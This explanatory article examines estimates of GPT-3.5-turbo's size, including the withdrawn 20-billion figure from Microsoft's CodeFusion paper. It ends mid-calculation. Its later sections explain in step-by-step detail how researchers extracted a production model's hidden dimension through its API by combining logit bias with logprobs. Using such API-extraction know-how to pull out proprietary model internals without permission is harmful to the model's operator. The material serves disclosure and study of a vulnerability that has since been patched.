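# Estimates of GPT-3.5-turbo's parameter count from leaks and logit analysis

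## GPT-3.5-turbo and the terms needed to discuss its size

GPT-3.5-turbo was a large language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by picking a continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the process. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5-turbo to outside developers on 1 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Customers used it through an API (application programming interface), a service that received text from their software and sent text back. The model stayed on servers that OpenAI controlled, so people could use it heavily for years without being able to inspect it.

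OpenAI never published the number of parameters, or learned values, in GPT-3.5-turbo. Two estimates circulate: 20 billion, from a table in a Microsoft paper that was later withdrawn, and about 7 billion, which people inferred from a 2024 measurement of one of the model's internal dimensions. An older figure, 175 billion, is the size of a different model but has also been attributed to GPT-3.5-turbo.

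### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5-turbo

OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which gives a parameter count of 175 billion and lists in a table the internal dimensions of that model and seven smaller ones. OpenAI sold the largest one under the name "davinci".

OpenAI then kept the davinci name for newer models, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Its model index, reproduced in a Microsoft support answer titled *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, listed both in a "GPT-3.5 series" built on a model called code-davinci-002. When ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as an update that OpenAI had not previously announced. OpenAI (2022) said only that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further on example conversations and human ratings) from a GPT-3.5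 model that finished training in early 2022.

OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo in March 2023, three months after ChatGPT. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the launch post, called it "the same model used in the ChatGPT product", priced it at a tenth of OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models, and reported that early testers had switched from text-davinci-003 with only small changes to their prompts. This links GPT-3.5-turbo to the March version of ChatGPT but doesn't establish that ChatGPT had used the same model in November. OpenAI had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December and credited "system-wide optimizations", which could mean a smaller model, better serving software, or both.

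Neither launch post gives a parameter count, and neither does OpenAI's reference page for developers, *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, which lists prices, text limits and versions. In the technical report for GPT-4, which also came out in March 2023, OpenAI stated that it was withholding all details of the architecture, "including model size". *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes this statement and attributes such secrecy to competition and safety.

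Many people said 175 billion parameters mostly because of the models' names. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, called text-davinci-003 "previously the most powerful GPT-3 model" on the day its successor came out. *ChatGPT*, from the British research centre CREST, described the chatbot as built on the GPT-3 family. Readers who looked up GPT-3 found the 175 billion figure. Statements by OpenAI's staff could reinforce it. In the interview *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI's Liam Fedus said that ChatGPT came from the same language model as InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-following system. AIwire had called InstructGPT a fine-tuned GPT-3, which would lead back to 175 billion, but the interview's own introduction called it a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

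Inferring GPT-3.5-turbo's size from its name is guesswork, because a company can train a new model of any size and call it 3.5. Few people would have guessed that it was smaller than GPT-3, partly because they had learned from GPT-3 in 2020 that bigger models do better, and GPT-3.5-turbo was clearly better than GPT-3.

### One name, several models

"GPT-3.5-turbo" was a product name, and OpenAI changed which model it referred to. Each dated version, or snapshot, had a suffix, usually the month and day, such as 0301 for 1 March. Without a suffix, the name gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to whichever snapshot OpenAI recommended at the time.

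| Version | Released | Shut down by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 1 March 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 6 November 2023 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | announced 25 January 2024 | 23 October 2026 |

Unlike the other versions, the instruct version continued a piece of text instead of answering chat messages. OpenAI offered it as the replacement for text-davinci-003. In an email that the developer Nils Durner reproduced, the company promised training similar to that of the text-davinci models and "the same speed as our turbo models". Equal speed is weak evidence of similar size, because speed also depends on the hardware and on how many customers share it.

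The 1106 version accepted about 16,000 tokens of text by default, and OpenAI limited its lower prices to that version. A smaller model would again explain the lower prices, but so would cheaper serving of the same model. OpenAI at first said that the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" would switch to 1106 on 11 December 2023, then dropped the plan, so anyone who queried that name that winter couldn't assume they were getting the newest version. OpenAI announced the last version, 0125, in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). It never said whether the versions shared a size, so a measurement of one may not hold for the others.

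Researchers can no longer test GPT-3.5-turbo through the ordinary API. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the source of the shutdown dates above, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for 0125, the plain name gpt-3.5-turbo and customers' fine-tuned copies. By November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns included no GPT-3.5 models. Microsoft, which sold the same models through its Azure cloud, had scheduled 1106, 0125 and instruct for retirement on 11 November 2025. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Without such an arrangement or a disclosure by OpenAI, there will be no measurements beyond those researchers took while the models were running.

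### What "size" means

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks. A common word is often one token, while a rare word is often split into several. The model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use, and for OpenAI's models of this generation it had about 100,000 entries.

The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden dimension. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it using the surrounding text without changing its length. The parameters are the numbers the layers use to calculate these adjustments. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use.

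The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and a hidden dimension, or width, of 12,288. The 6.7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Layers consist mostly of matrices (grids of numbers) that turn one vector into another. A matrix that turns a vector of length 4,096 into another of the same length holds 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 17 million. At length 12,288, it holds about 151 million, nine times as many. A wider model therefore usually has far more parameters per layer, but the width alone doesn't determine the number of layers. Carlini and colleagues say only that a model's width is "often correlated with" its total parameter count.

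(A possible confusion: early versions of GPT-3.5-turbo could handle about 4,096 tokens of text at once. That limit has nothing to do with the hidden dimension, although 4,096 will turn up again as an estimate of that too.)

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters, so "size" has one meaning. GPT-3 is dense, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) listed it as "the largest known dense language model". The word "dense" excludes mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which a layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them.

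A hypothetical MoE model has 2 billion parameters that every token uses, plus eight experts of 5 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token. Its total parameter count is 2 + 8 × 5 = 42 billion. Its active parameter count, the number used for each token, is 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 billion. The model could correctly be called either "a 12B model" or "a 42B model", and any figure for GPT-3.5-turbo is ambiguous in the same way unless it is labeled as total or active.

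### From hidden vector to probabilities

The evidence from the API comes from the last step of the computation, which is simple enough to do by hand. Imagine a model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens: "mat", "sofa", "roof" and "moon". The prompt is "The cat sat on the". (Strictly, the toy model would need those words in its vocabulary too; ignore that.)

The layers produce a final hidden vector, say (2, 1). The model then uses the output matrix, which has one row per token, to turn these two numbers into four raw scores called logits, one for each token. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry of the hidden vector by the matching entry in that token's row and adds the results. For "moon", whose row is (−1, 2), the logit is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0.

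Logits can be any numbers, including negative ones, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all four, which here is 31.19.

| Token | Row of output matrix | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 64.4% | −0.44 |
| sofa | (1, 0) | 2 | 23.7% | −1.44 |
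| roof | (0, 1) | 1 | 8.7% | −2.44 |
| moon | (−1, 2) | 0 | 3.2% | −3.44 |

The model then picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the prompt and repeats the whole process.

If another prompt, "The rocket flew to the", produces the hidden vector (−1, 1), the logits are 0 for "mat", −1 for "sofa", 1 for "roof" and 3 for "moon", which gets 83% of the probability. The ranking has changed completely, but in both cases the logit of "mat" equals the sum of the logits of "sofa" and "roof", and the logit of "moon" is twice that of "roof" minus that of "sofa". This holds for every prompt because all four logits come from the same two hidden numbers through the same fixed matrix, so they can vary in only two independent directions.

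*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that if a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of *d*, its logits can vary in at most *d* independent directions. A customer might therefore be able to infer the hidden dimension from the model's outputs. The paper estimates that GPT-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension is about 4,096.

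### Logprobs and logit bias

To find that trace a customer needs numbers, and a normal API reply contains only text. Two optional features supplied them.

The first term is "logprob", the natural logarithm of a token's probability, as in the last column of the table. Willison (2023) explained in *LLM 0.11* that developers using the instruct version could request up to five alternatives for each token, along with their scores. In November 2023 OpenAI announced the feature for the chat versions as well. Developers use it, for instance, to build autocomplete or to see how confident the model was.

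In the toy model, each logprob is the logit minus 3.44. The amount subtracted varies between prompts but is the same for every token within a prompt, so the differences between logprobs equal the differences between logits. A user can't recover the overall level of the logits, because adding 10 to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The second feature, logit bias, lets the user add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. Its usual purpose is to ban or encourage a word. OpenAI allowed values from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens per request, according to Carlini and colleagues.

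Used together, the two features reveal logits that neither reveals alone. Suppose the toy API shows only the two most likely tokens, which for the cat prompt are "mat" and "sofa", not "moon". If the user adds a bias of 5 to "moon", its logit rises from 0 to 5 and it becomes the most likely token. The API now returns a logprob of −0.19 for "moon" and −2.19 for "mat", a difference of 2. Subtracting the bias of 5 shows that the natural logit of "moon" is 3 below that of "mat", as in the table. Repeating this with other tokens recovers all the logits, up to that unknown overall level.

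### Why anyone wanted the number

In 2020, parameter count was a decent indicator of a model's ability. Brown and colleagues trained eight GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and averaged their scores over 42 benchmarks. The scores rose with size, and rose faster when the prompt included worked examples. If GPT-3.5-turbo had 20 billion parameters, then within three years OpenAI had built a more useful model than GPT-3 with about a ninth of the parameters, or a twenty-fifth if it had 7 billion. Better data, longer training and fine-tuning would then have produced gains that people had credited to scale. A dense model with 175 billion parameters would not support this conclusion, and an MoE model with few active parameters but a large total would support it only partly.

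Size also mattered because it affects how much a model costs to run. A model needs memory for all its parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes and need at least five of the 80-gigabyte processors that data centres were using in 2023. Seven billion take up 14 gigabytes and fit on one processor, leaving ample room to serve many users at once. Processing each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens at launch. A competitor who believed the model had 175 billion parameters might have concluded that OpenAI was selling at a loss to win customers, while one who believed it had 7 billion could have thought the same price was comfortably profitable.

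## The 20 billion figure in Microsoft's CodeFusion paper

The claim that GPT-3.5-turbo has 20 billion parameters spread from a paper about a much smaller model. In *CodeFusion*, Singh, Cambronero and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) described a 75-million-parameter model that turns plain-English requests into code. They tested it on Bash (a language for typing commands to a computer), Python, and the rules that change how a cell looks in Excel.

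GPT-3.5-turbo writes a program one token at a time and can't easily revise earlier lines. CodeFusion, a diffusion model, starts with random noise in place of the whole program and removes the noise in steps, guided by the request, so any part can change until the end. Singh and colleagues reported that CodeFusion matched far larger models on top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first answer, and beat them when the best of three or five answers counted, because its answers varied more.

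The main results table in Microsoft's CodeFusion paper gave a size for each competing model. It listed ChatGPT as gpt-3.5-turbo, with a size of "20B". The paper cited no source for this figure and didn't specify whether it meant total or active parameters.

### Withdrawal and revision

Singh and colleagues posted the paper on a preprint server on 26 October 2023. On the *CodeFusion* page at Hugging Face, a site where people share models and discuss papers, one commenter soon pointed out the 20B figure and another wondered whether it was a typo. The Chinese AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan reported in *A screenshot of a Microsoft paper* (2023) that screenshots of the table were circulating widely, that the story was among the top searches on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and that someone had already changed Wikipedia's figure for GPT-3.5 to 20B.

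The paper's first author, Mukul Singh, withdrew it on 30 October, the day before that report came out, and filed a further withdrawn version on 1 November. In the note now attached to the record, the authors call the figure an "inappropriately sourced conjecture". They say they took it from one article without citing it and "do not have direct knowledge or verification of this information".

On 2 November Microsoft posted a new copy of the paper by Singh and colleagues on its research site, in a file named "CodeFusion-Revised-CameraReady" (camera-ready means the final version sent to a conference). A Korean blogger, xdots (2023), looked at this copy within a week and reported that it listed ChatGPT's size as "Unknown". One blog post is thin evidence, but the observation was very simple to make. Singh and colleagues then published the paper in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language-technology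 conference held in Singapore that December. The abstract still compares CodeFusion with systems of 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a range that never depended on ChatGPT's size because the upper end came from GPT-3.

### The Forbes article

The CodeFusion paper had relied on a Forbes article from February 2023, apparently by Aleks Farseev. SomeOddCodeGuy followed the link and quoted the key passage in *Clearing up confusion*, a forum post written the day after the note appeared. The passage describes ChatGPT as "smaller (20 billion vs. 175 billion parameters) and therefore faster" than GPT-3, and as more accurate in conversation. It gives no source for the 20 billion figure.

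The Forbes article also appeared in February 2023, before OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo. Its figure was for ChatGPT, but Singh and colleagues applied it to gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's launch post equated the two only as of March, so even if Forbes was right about the model it described, the number may not apply to gpt-3.5-turbo.

The same figure appears, again without a source, in *What is the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3?*, an article on the technology site gHacks. The article attributes ChatGPT's smaller size to its training on chatbot conversations. That explanation doesn't work, because developers choose the number of parameters before training and can train a model of any size on conversations. In the comments, a reader who had found no support for the 20 billion figure asked where it came from. The article is undated, so it's unclear whether one publication copied the other or both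 repeated an older rumor.

Forum users guessed at where the number first came from. One suggested that somebody had confused ChatGPT with GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with a similar name and 20 billion parameters. Another pointed to a remark by someone who had worked on deploying GPT-3, who said that engineering had cut the model's "footprint" by 10 to 20 times. A listener might have taken this to mean a tenth as many parameters, or 17.5 billion, but engineers can also shrink a model's footprint by storing each parameter in fewer bytes. Both guesses are plausible, but neither has any evidence beyond the rough match in numbers.

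### Why people believed it

Most people who saw the table that October knew nothing about the Forbes article. They saw a size for a secret model in a paper from OpenAI's close partner. Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 in September 2020 (Thompson, 2022, *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*) and sold OpenAI's models through its cloud, so it was natural to assume that its researchers had reliable information.

The figure was also consistent with GPT-3.5-turbo's high speed and its price, which was a tenth of text-davinci-003's. Small models had recently improved too. Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was good enough that several forum users thought a model three times its size could plausibly match GPT-3.5-turbo.

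One user did the calculation, with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model. The formula estimates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text (so lower is better), from its parameter count *N* and the number of tokens in its training data, *D*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Meta trained Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.921. A model with 20 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens gives 1.905, which is slightly better. So a 20-billion-parameter model could beat one more than three times its size if OpenAI had trained it on 6.5 times as much text. This is a fair reply to the people who called 20 billion impossible, but it isn't evidence that the figure is true, because the user took the 13 trillion from a popular estimate for GPT-4 and assumed it also applied to GPT-3.5-turbo.

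Other users remained doubtful. Some thought 20 billion parameters were too few for a model that followed detailed instructions so well, or that covered so many facts and languages. Xinzhiyuan reported a theory that 20B was a typo for 120B or 200B. The withdrawal note rules this out, since the Forbes passage it cites contains the same number.

The technology news site The Decoder accepted the figure. Its article *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* put the word "leak" in quotation marks but still presented 20 billion parameters as the size of the model behind free ChatGPT. It also suggested that OpenAI had "presumably massively distilled and compressed" GPT-3. (Distillation means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one.) This was a guess based on an unsourced number, and even if the model did have 20 billion parameters, OpenAI could have trained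 it from scratch.

### A leak or a bad citation

Some readers took the withdrawal for a cover-up. They thought Microsoft's researchers knew the real size, printed it by accident, and then needed an innocent explanation. One forum user thought it very unlikely that Microsoft Research didn't know the scale of ChatGPT. Another couldn't believe that professional scientists would put a number from Forbes in a table. The withdrawal might also look suspicious because the authors took down the whole paper when they could have posted a new version with one cell changed.

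These points are weaker than they look. Microsoft and OpenAI would have had reason to want a false number removed as quickly as a true one, especially once people were repeating it as a disclosure by Microsoft. Working at Microsoft also doesn't by itself give a researcher access to OpenAI's secrets. In December 2024, *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a paper from another team with Microsoft authors that introduced a benchmark for finding errors in medical notes, listed ChatGPT at about 175 billion parameters and described most of its model sizes as estimates. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) also presented those estimates as previously unknown sizes, although the one for ChatGPT was almost nine times the CodeFusion figure.

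The evidence better supports the authors' own account. The article they blamed came out eight months before their paper and gives the same figure for ChatGPT. They needed model sizes for a table, and OpenAI had published nothing they could use for this model, but anyone searching the web for ChatGPT's size could have found the 20 billion figure. Printing it without a citation was careless, but that kind of carelessness is plausible because CodeFusion's argument didn't depend on the number.

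One forum user supposed that an insider had told Forbes about a model that OpenAI was preparing to release. That would explain both the February date and the later match with gpt-3.5-turbo. It's possible, but nobody in the discussion offered any evidence for it.

The withdrawal means that, unless the authors were lying, their table adds no evidence to the Forbes article, though 20 billion could still be correct. Some later writers missed this. *Models • ChatGPT*, a set of online notes, describes the Microsoft paper as having "(likely accidentally) confirmed previous rumors" of 20 billion parameters. But the paper can't confirm the rumor if Singh and colleagues got the number from an article that was itself repeating it. When Thompson last updated his page in July 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawal, his timeline still listed Microsoft as revealing on 26 October 2023 that ChatGPT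 "is only 20B parameters".

### The paper's own test scores

The paper's experiments don't separately support the 20 billion figure. They could have if larger models had scored higher and ChatGPT had scored what a 20-billion-parameter model should. But on Python, Singh and colleagues reported a top-1 score of 80.6 for ChatGPT and 80.1 for CodeGen, a code-writing model with 350 million parameters. ChatGPT would be 57 times the size of CodeGen if it had 20 billion parameters and 500 times the size if it had 175 billion, and the half-point difference in their scores doesn't favor either estimate.

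In Xinzhiyuan's summary of the table, GPT-3 was the only model that beat CodeFusion on Python, so CodeFusion, with 75 million parameters, did at least as well as ChatGPT. Estimating ChatGPT's size from these results would therefore give an implausibly low figure of a few hundred million parameters at most.

One reason is that the researchers fine-tuned CodeGen for the task, whereas they gave ChatGPT only five worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning can train a small model to give the kind of answer a test requires, and this can make up for a large difference in general ability.

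The scoring method probably narrowed the gaps further. For Python, as xdots notes, the paper used CodeBERTScore, which uses another language model to measure how closely the generated code resembles a reference answer, without running the code. A program with one fatal mistake can still score high if it closely resembles the correct one, while a working program that takes a different approach can lose points. If a larger model is better mainly at getting the details right or finding another valid solution, that advantage may barely show up in the score.

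## Measuring the hidden dimension through the API

The 20 billion figure was not based on a measurement. In early 2024, two research groups working separately measured GPT-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension by sending requests through the API and counting the independent directions in which the model's outputs varied. One group published its measurement along with a guess, and the other found the exact value but agreed not to publish it.

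### Counting directions

The toy model from earlier had a hidden dimension of 2. Its logits for "mat", "sofa", "roof" and "moon" were (3, 2, 1, 0) for the cat prompt and (0, −1, 1, 3) for the rocket prompt. If a third prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 2), its logits are (3, 1, 2, 3), which is the sum of the first two lists.

The sum is neat because of the numbers chosen, but the outputs had to be related in some such way. The toy model's logits vary in only two independent directions, so any third output is a mixture of these two.

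For a real model, call the output matrix *W*, with one row per token and *d* columns, where *d* is the hidden dimension. Put the hidden vectors for *n* prompts side by side in a matrix *H*, and their logits side by side in a matrix *Q*. Then

Q = W × H

Every column of *Q* is a mixture of the *d* columns of *W*, so *Q* has at most *d* independent directions, however many prompts go into it. Carlini and colleagues prove that it has exactly *d* if the output matrix and the collected hidden vectors both use all *d* dimensions. A user can therefore find *d* by collecting outputs until new ones stop adding independent directions.

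Each singular value measures how strongly the data vary along one direction, so the number of nonzero singular values is the number of directions in which the data vary. The three toy outputs have singular values of 5.9, 3.6 and 0, so they vary in two directions. Real models round their numbers, often to 16 bits, which turns the zeros into small positive values. Researchers therefore look for the point where the singular values suddenly become tiny. This drop is visible only if some values come after it, so the user needs more than *d* outputs. Finlayson and colleagues found that about 1,000 extra were enough.

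The API supplied logprobs, which differ from logits by an unknown constant for each prompt. Finlayson and colleagues removed this constant by subtracting each output's average from all its entries. For the cat prompt, the logits and the logprobs both become (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5).

### Getting past the top five

The count requires scores for thousands of tokens per prompt, but OpenAI's API returned at most five. Logit bias can reveal the others four at a time, using the method that revealed the score of "moon" in the toy model. A large bias lifts four tokens into the top five alongside the prompt's most likely token, which serves as the reference, as "mat" did. Each request covers another four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

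Carlini and colleagues point out that almost any subset of tokens larger than the hidden dimension gives the same count as the whole vocabulary. With 5,000 tokens, a prompt takes 1,250 requests, and 6,000 prompts take 7.5 million. The researchers reduced the number of requests further by using the bias to make the model repeat one token. Each repetition lengthened the text, so a single reply contained scores for several prompts.

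OpenAI's API could also return slightly different logprobs for identical requests. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. Combining logprobs from two copies would produce an output that neither had given. To avoid this, they left the top two tokens unbiased in every request and used the gap between those tokens' logprobs to identify which copy had answered. This left room for only three new tokens per request.

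### The published reading

Finlayson and colleagues first tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models, using members with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024. Each time, the singular values dropped exactly at the model's hidden dimension. They then queried version 0125 of GPT-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024 and collected nearly 6,000 outputs. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

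This measurement rules out GPT-3's hidden dimension of 12,288 for GPT-3.5-turbo. At that size, there would have been no drop within 6,000 outputs, because each new output would still have added a direction.

The commonly quoted hidden dimension of 4,096 is inferred from a higher measurement. Finlayson and colleagues treated that measurement as an upper limit and guessed 4,096 because developers traditionally choose powers of two for this dimension (4,096 is 2^12) and because faulty outputs, whether from their own code or OpenAI's, could only raise the measurement. They calculated that 504 corrupted outputs would make a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 look like one with 4,600.

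The paper explains this, but its abstract gives only the estimate of about 4,096. The slides for an April talk by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), *How to Find ChatGPT's Hidden Size, and Other Low-rank Logit Tricks*, also give only the estimate, labeling the GPT-3.5-turbo plot "d ≈ 4096". Neither the abstract nor the slides mention that the drop came about 500 places later.

### The reading that OpenAI confirmed

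Carlini and colleagues tested their version of the method more widely, starting with six open models whose dimensions they could look up.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Carlini and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 Small and found why the method had undercounted its dimensions. At ordinary precision, the model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions. The other 11 appeared at higher precision but were very faint. The method counts the directions a model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than its designers provided.

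With OpenAI's permission, the researchers ran the attack on five of its production models. They recovered hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, at a cost of $1 or $2 each. They also measured two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, instruct for about $200 and 1106 for about $800. OpenAI confirmed all five results were exactly right.

The paper omits the hidden dimensions of the two GPT-3.5-turbo versions because OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish them. They agreed and deleted the data. They did publish the figures for the three other models because OpenAI was already retiring those. Readers can't infer the missing dimensions from the reported costs either, since the query counts listed beside them are loose upper limits and are the same for both versions.

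This is very good evidence that the method works on OpenAI's API, including on models sold as GPT-3.5-turbo. But it provides no public figure for those models, and it isn't a direct check on the 4,600 reading, because Finlayson and colleagues measured a later version.

### 4,096 or 4,608

The case for 4,096 depends on several hundred outputs having been faulty. Finlayson and colleagues are right that faulty outputs would raise the estimate, because a garbled output is almost never a linear combination of the good ones and so adds a dimension. The drop in singular values came at a single index on Pythia but was spread over about 50 on GPT-3.5-turbo, which also suggests some contamination.

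The amount of error needed is harder to accept, because getting from 4,096 to a reading between 4,600 and 4,650 takes 504 to 554 extra directions. If each came from one bad output, 8% or 9% of the collected outputs were bad. Carlini and colleagues got exact answers from the same API, so errors on that scale were avoidable. They could still have come from a bug in one group's code or a fingerprint that sometimes failed to tell two copies apart, but nobody has shown that either happened.

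Hidden dimensions are commonly powers of two, but OpenAI has often used other sizes, such as 768 in GPT-2 Small, 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, 1,536 in babbage-002 and 12,288 in GPT-3. Powers of two are more common elsewhere. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 open models. Of these, 28 have a power of two as their hidden dimension, including nine with 4,096, and none has 4,608.

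The number 4,608, which is nine times 512, matters because it lies inside the raw range, so at most 42 faulty outputs, and possibly none, would be needed to explain the reading. Erdil (2024) proposed it in *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a few days after the paper came out. Nvidia's A100, a processor common in data centres at the time, has 108 units that share the work of multiplying matrices. Erdil argued that because 108 is divisible by nine, a matrix dimension that is also divisible by nine splits well among them. He thought there was about an even chance that 4,608 was the true value.

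The hardware argument is suggestive at best. None of the known OpenAI dimensions above is a multiple of nine, although OpenAI may have designed some of those models for other processors. The match with the raw range is better evidence, but it could be luck, because a range of about 50 whole numbers has roughly a one in ten chance of containing a multiple of 512.

The hidden dimension seems about equally likely to be 4,096 or 4,608. Developers choose 4,096 much more often, but 4,608 fits what Finlayson and colleagues observed without requiring several hundred errors. A true value somewhat above 4,650 is also possible if the model barely used some of its dimensions, as GPT-2 Small did. But only 1.4% of GPT-2 Small's dimensions went undetected. For GPT-3.5-turbo to have 5,120 dimensions, the next size up in the LLaMA family, at least 9% would have to have gone undetected, and none of the larger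 models that Carlini and colleagues tested came close to that share.

Whether the hidden dimension is 4,096 or 4,608 affects the parameter estimate less than the other unknowns in getting from that dimension to roughly 7 billion parameters. A 4,608 by 4,608 matrix holds about 27% more numbers than a 4,096 by 4,096 one.

### How the API changed

Carlini's group had thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on the APIs then in use. They report that they had a working version in November and warned the affected companies in December. After a 90-day waiting period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Finlayson and colleagues had finished collecting their data less than two weeks before OpenAI's change.

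These dates make it possible, though it would be odd, that OpenAI had disguised the model's width before Finlayson and colleagues measured it. Carlini and colleagues' paper describes a defence that adds extra directions filled with faint random noise to the last step, so that the model looks wider than it is. They used it to make GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions. OpenAI had known about the attack for over a month when Finlayson and colleagues began their queries, and adding 512 such directions to 4,096 would give exactly 4,608. There's no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the defence it is known to have adopted was simpler.

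That defence was to stop logit bias from affecting the reported scores. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer whose code had stopped working noticed that the bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the logprobs. In the toy model, a bias of 5 on "moon" would still make the model write "moon" most of the time, but the two visible scores would stay at −0.44 for "mat" and −1.44 for "sofa". Around the same time, according to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs*, users could see the top 20 logprobs instead of the top five, still far fewer than the thousands that the count requires.

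The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. A user can ignore the logprobs and raise the bias on a token until the model starts to pick it. In the toy model, "moon" overtakes "mat" once the bias passes 3, so their logits differ by 3. Finding that point for every token takes many more requests, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about ten times as much when users can't combine the two features.

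In July 2026 Ellis and colleagues presented NightVision, a method that needs no logit bias. (They write that users of commercial APIs can no longer bias logits, but OpenAI still offered the setting on some chat models in December 2026.) NightVision uses only the logprob of the token that the model writes. It sends each prompt repeatedly and records the tokens that come up. The prompts are random strings of five characters, such as emoji, Braille and Hebrew letters, because a model spreads its probability over many tokens when the next one is hard to predict. After enough repetitions, some tokens have come up for nearly every prompt. NightVision then drops the prompts and tokens with gaps, leaving a complete table of scores whose directions it can count.

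The result is much rougher than the 2024 measurements. The values slope down gradually instead of dropping sharply, so NightVision has to estimate where the bend is before rounding up to a multiple of 128. Ellis and colleagues tested it on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for 12. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose true value is 4,096, the method searched for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077 and so missed it, probably because even the largest budget, about 800 billion tokens per model, hadn't produced enough samples. Where NightVision got within 30% of the true value, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method of Carlini and colleagues would have needed.

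NightVision also estimates how many layers a model has by timing the API's replies to long prompts, then uses the layer count to estimate the total parameter count. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 53% on average, even when NightVision was given the correct hidden dimension.

Ellis and colleagues report results only for open models, although the last version of GPT-3.5-turbo stayed online until October 2026. Even if someone had run NightVision on it, an average error of 23% would have been too large to distinguish a hidden dimension of 4,096 from one of 4,608, which is 12.5% larger.

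## From hidden dimension to parameter count, with checks from knowledge and price

The 7 billion figure comes from a single paragraph by Finlayson and colleagues. They warn that a hidden dimension isn't enough to determine a parameter count, but note that most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters. They infer that GPT-3.5-turbo probably has "a similar number of active parameters", and add that its total could be much higher if it is an MoE model. Calling GPT-3.5-turbo "a 7B model" leaves out both the word "active" and the warning about MoE models.

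They expect GPT-3.5-turbo to resemble other models because a very different parameter count would make it unusually narrow or wide for its size, and such models often perform worse. They also note that OpenAI was still developing the model and cutting its price, so its size may have changed over time.

### Working out 7 billion

Finlayson and colleagues don't show a calculation, so the arithmetic here isn't theirs. But a common rule of thumb for dense models gives the same answer. If *d* is the hidden dimension, then

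parameters ≈ 12 × layers × d²

The 12 comes from the two parts of a standard layer. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, has four *d* by *d* matrices, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, uses one matrix to expand the vector to four times its length and another to shrink it back, for a total of 8d² parameters.

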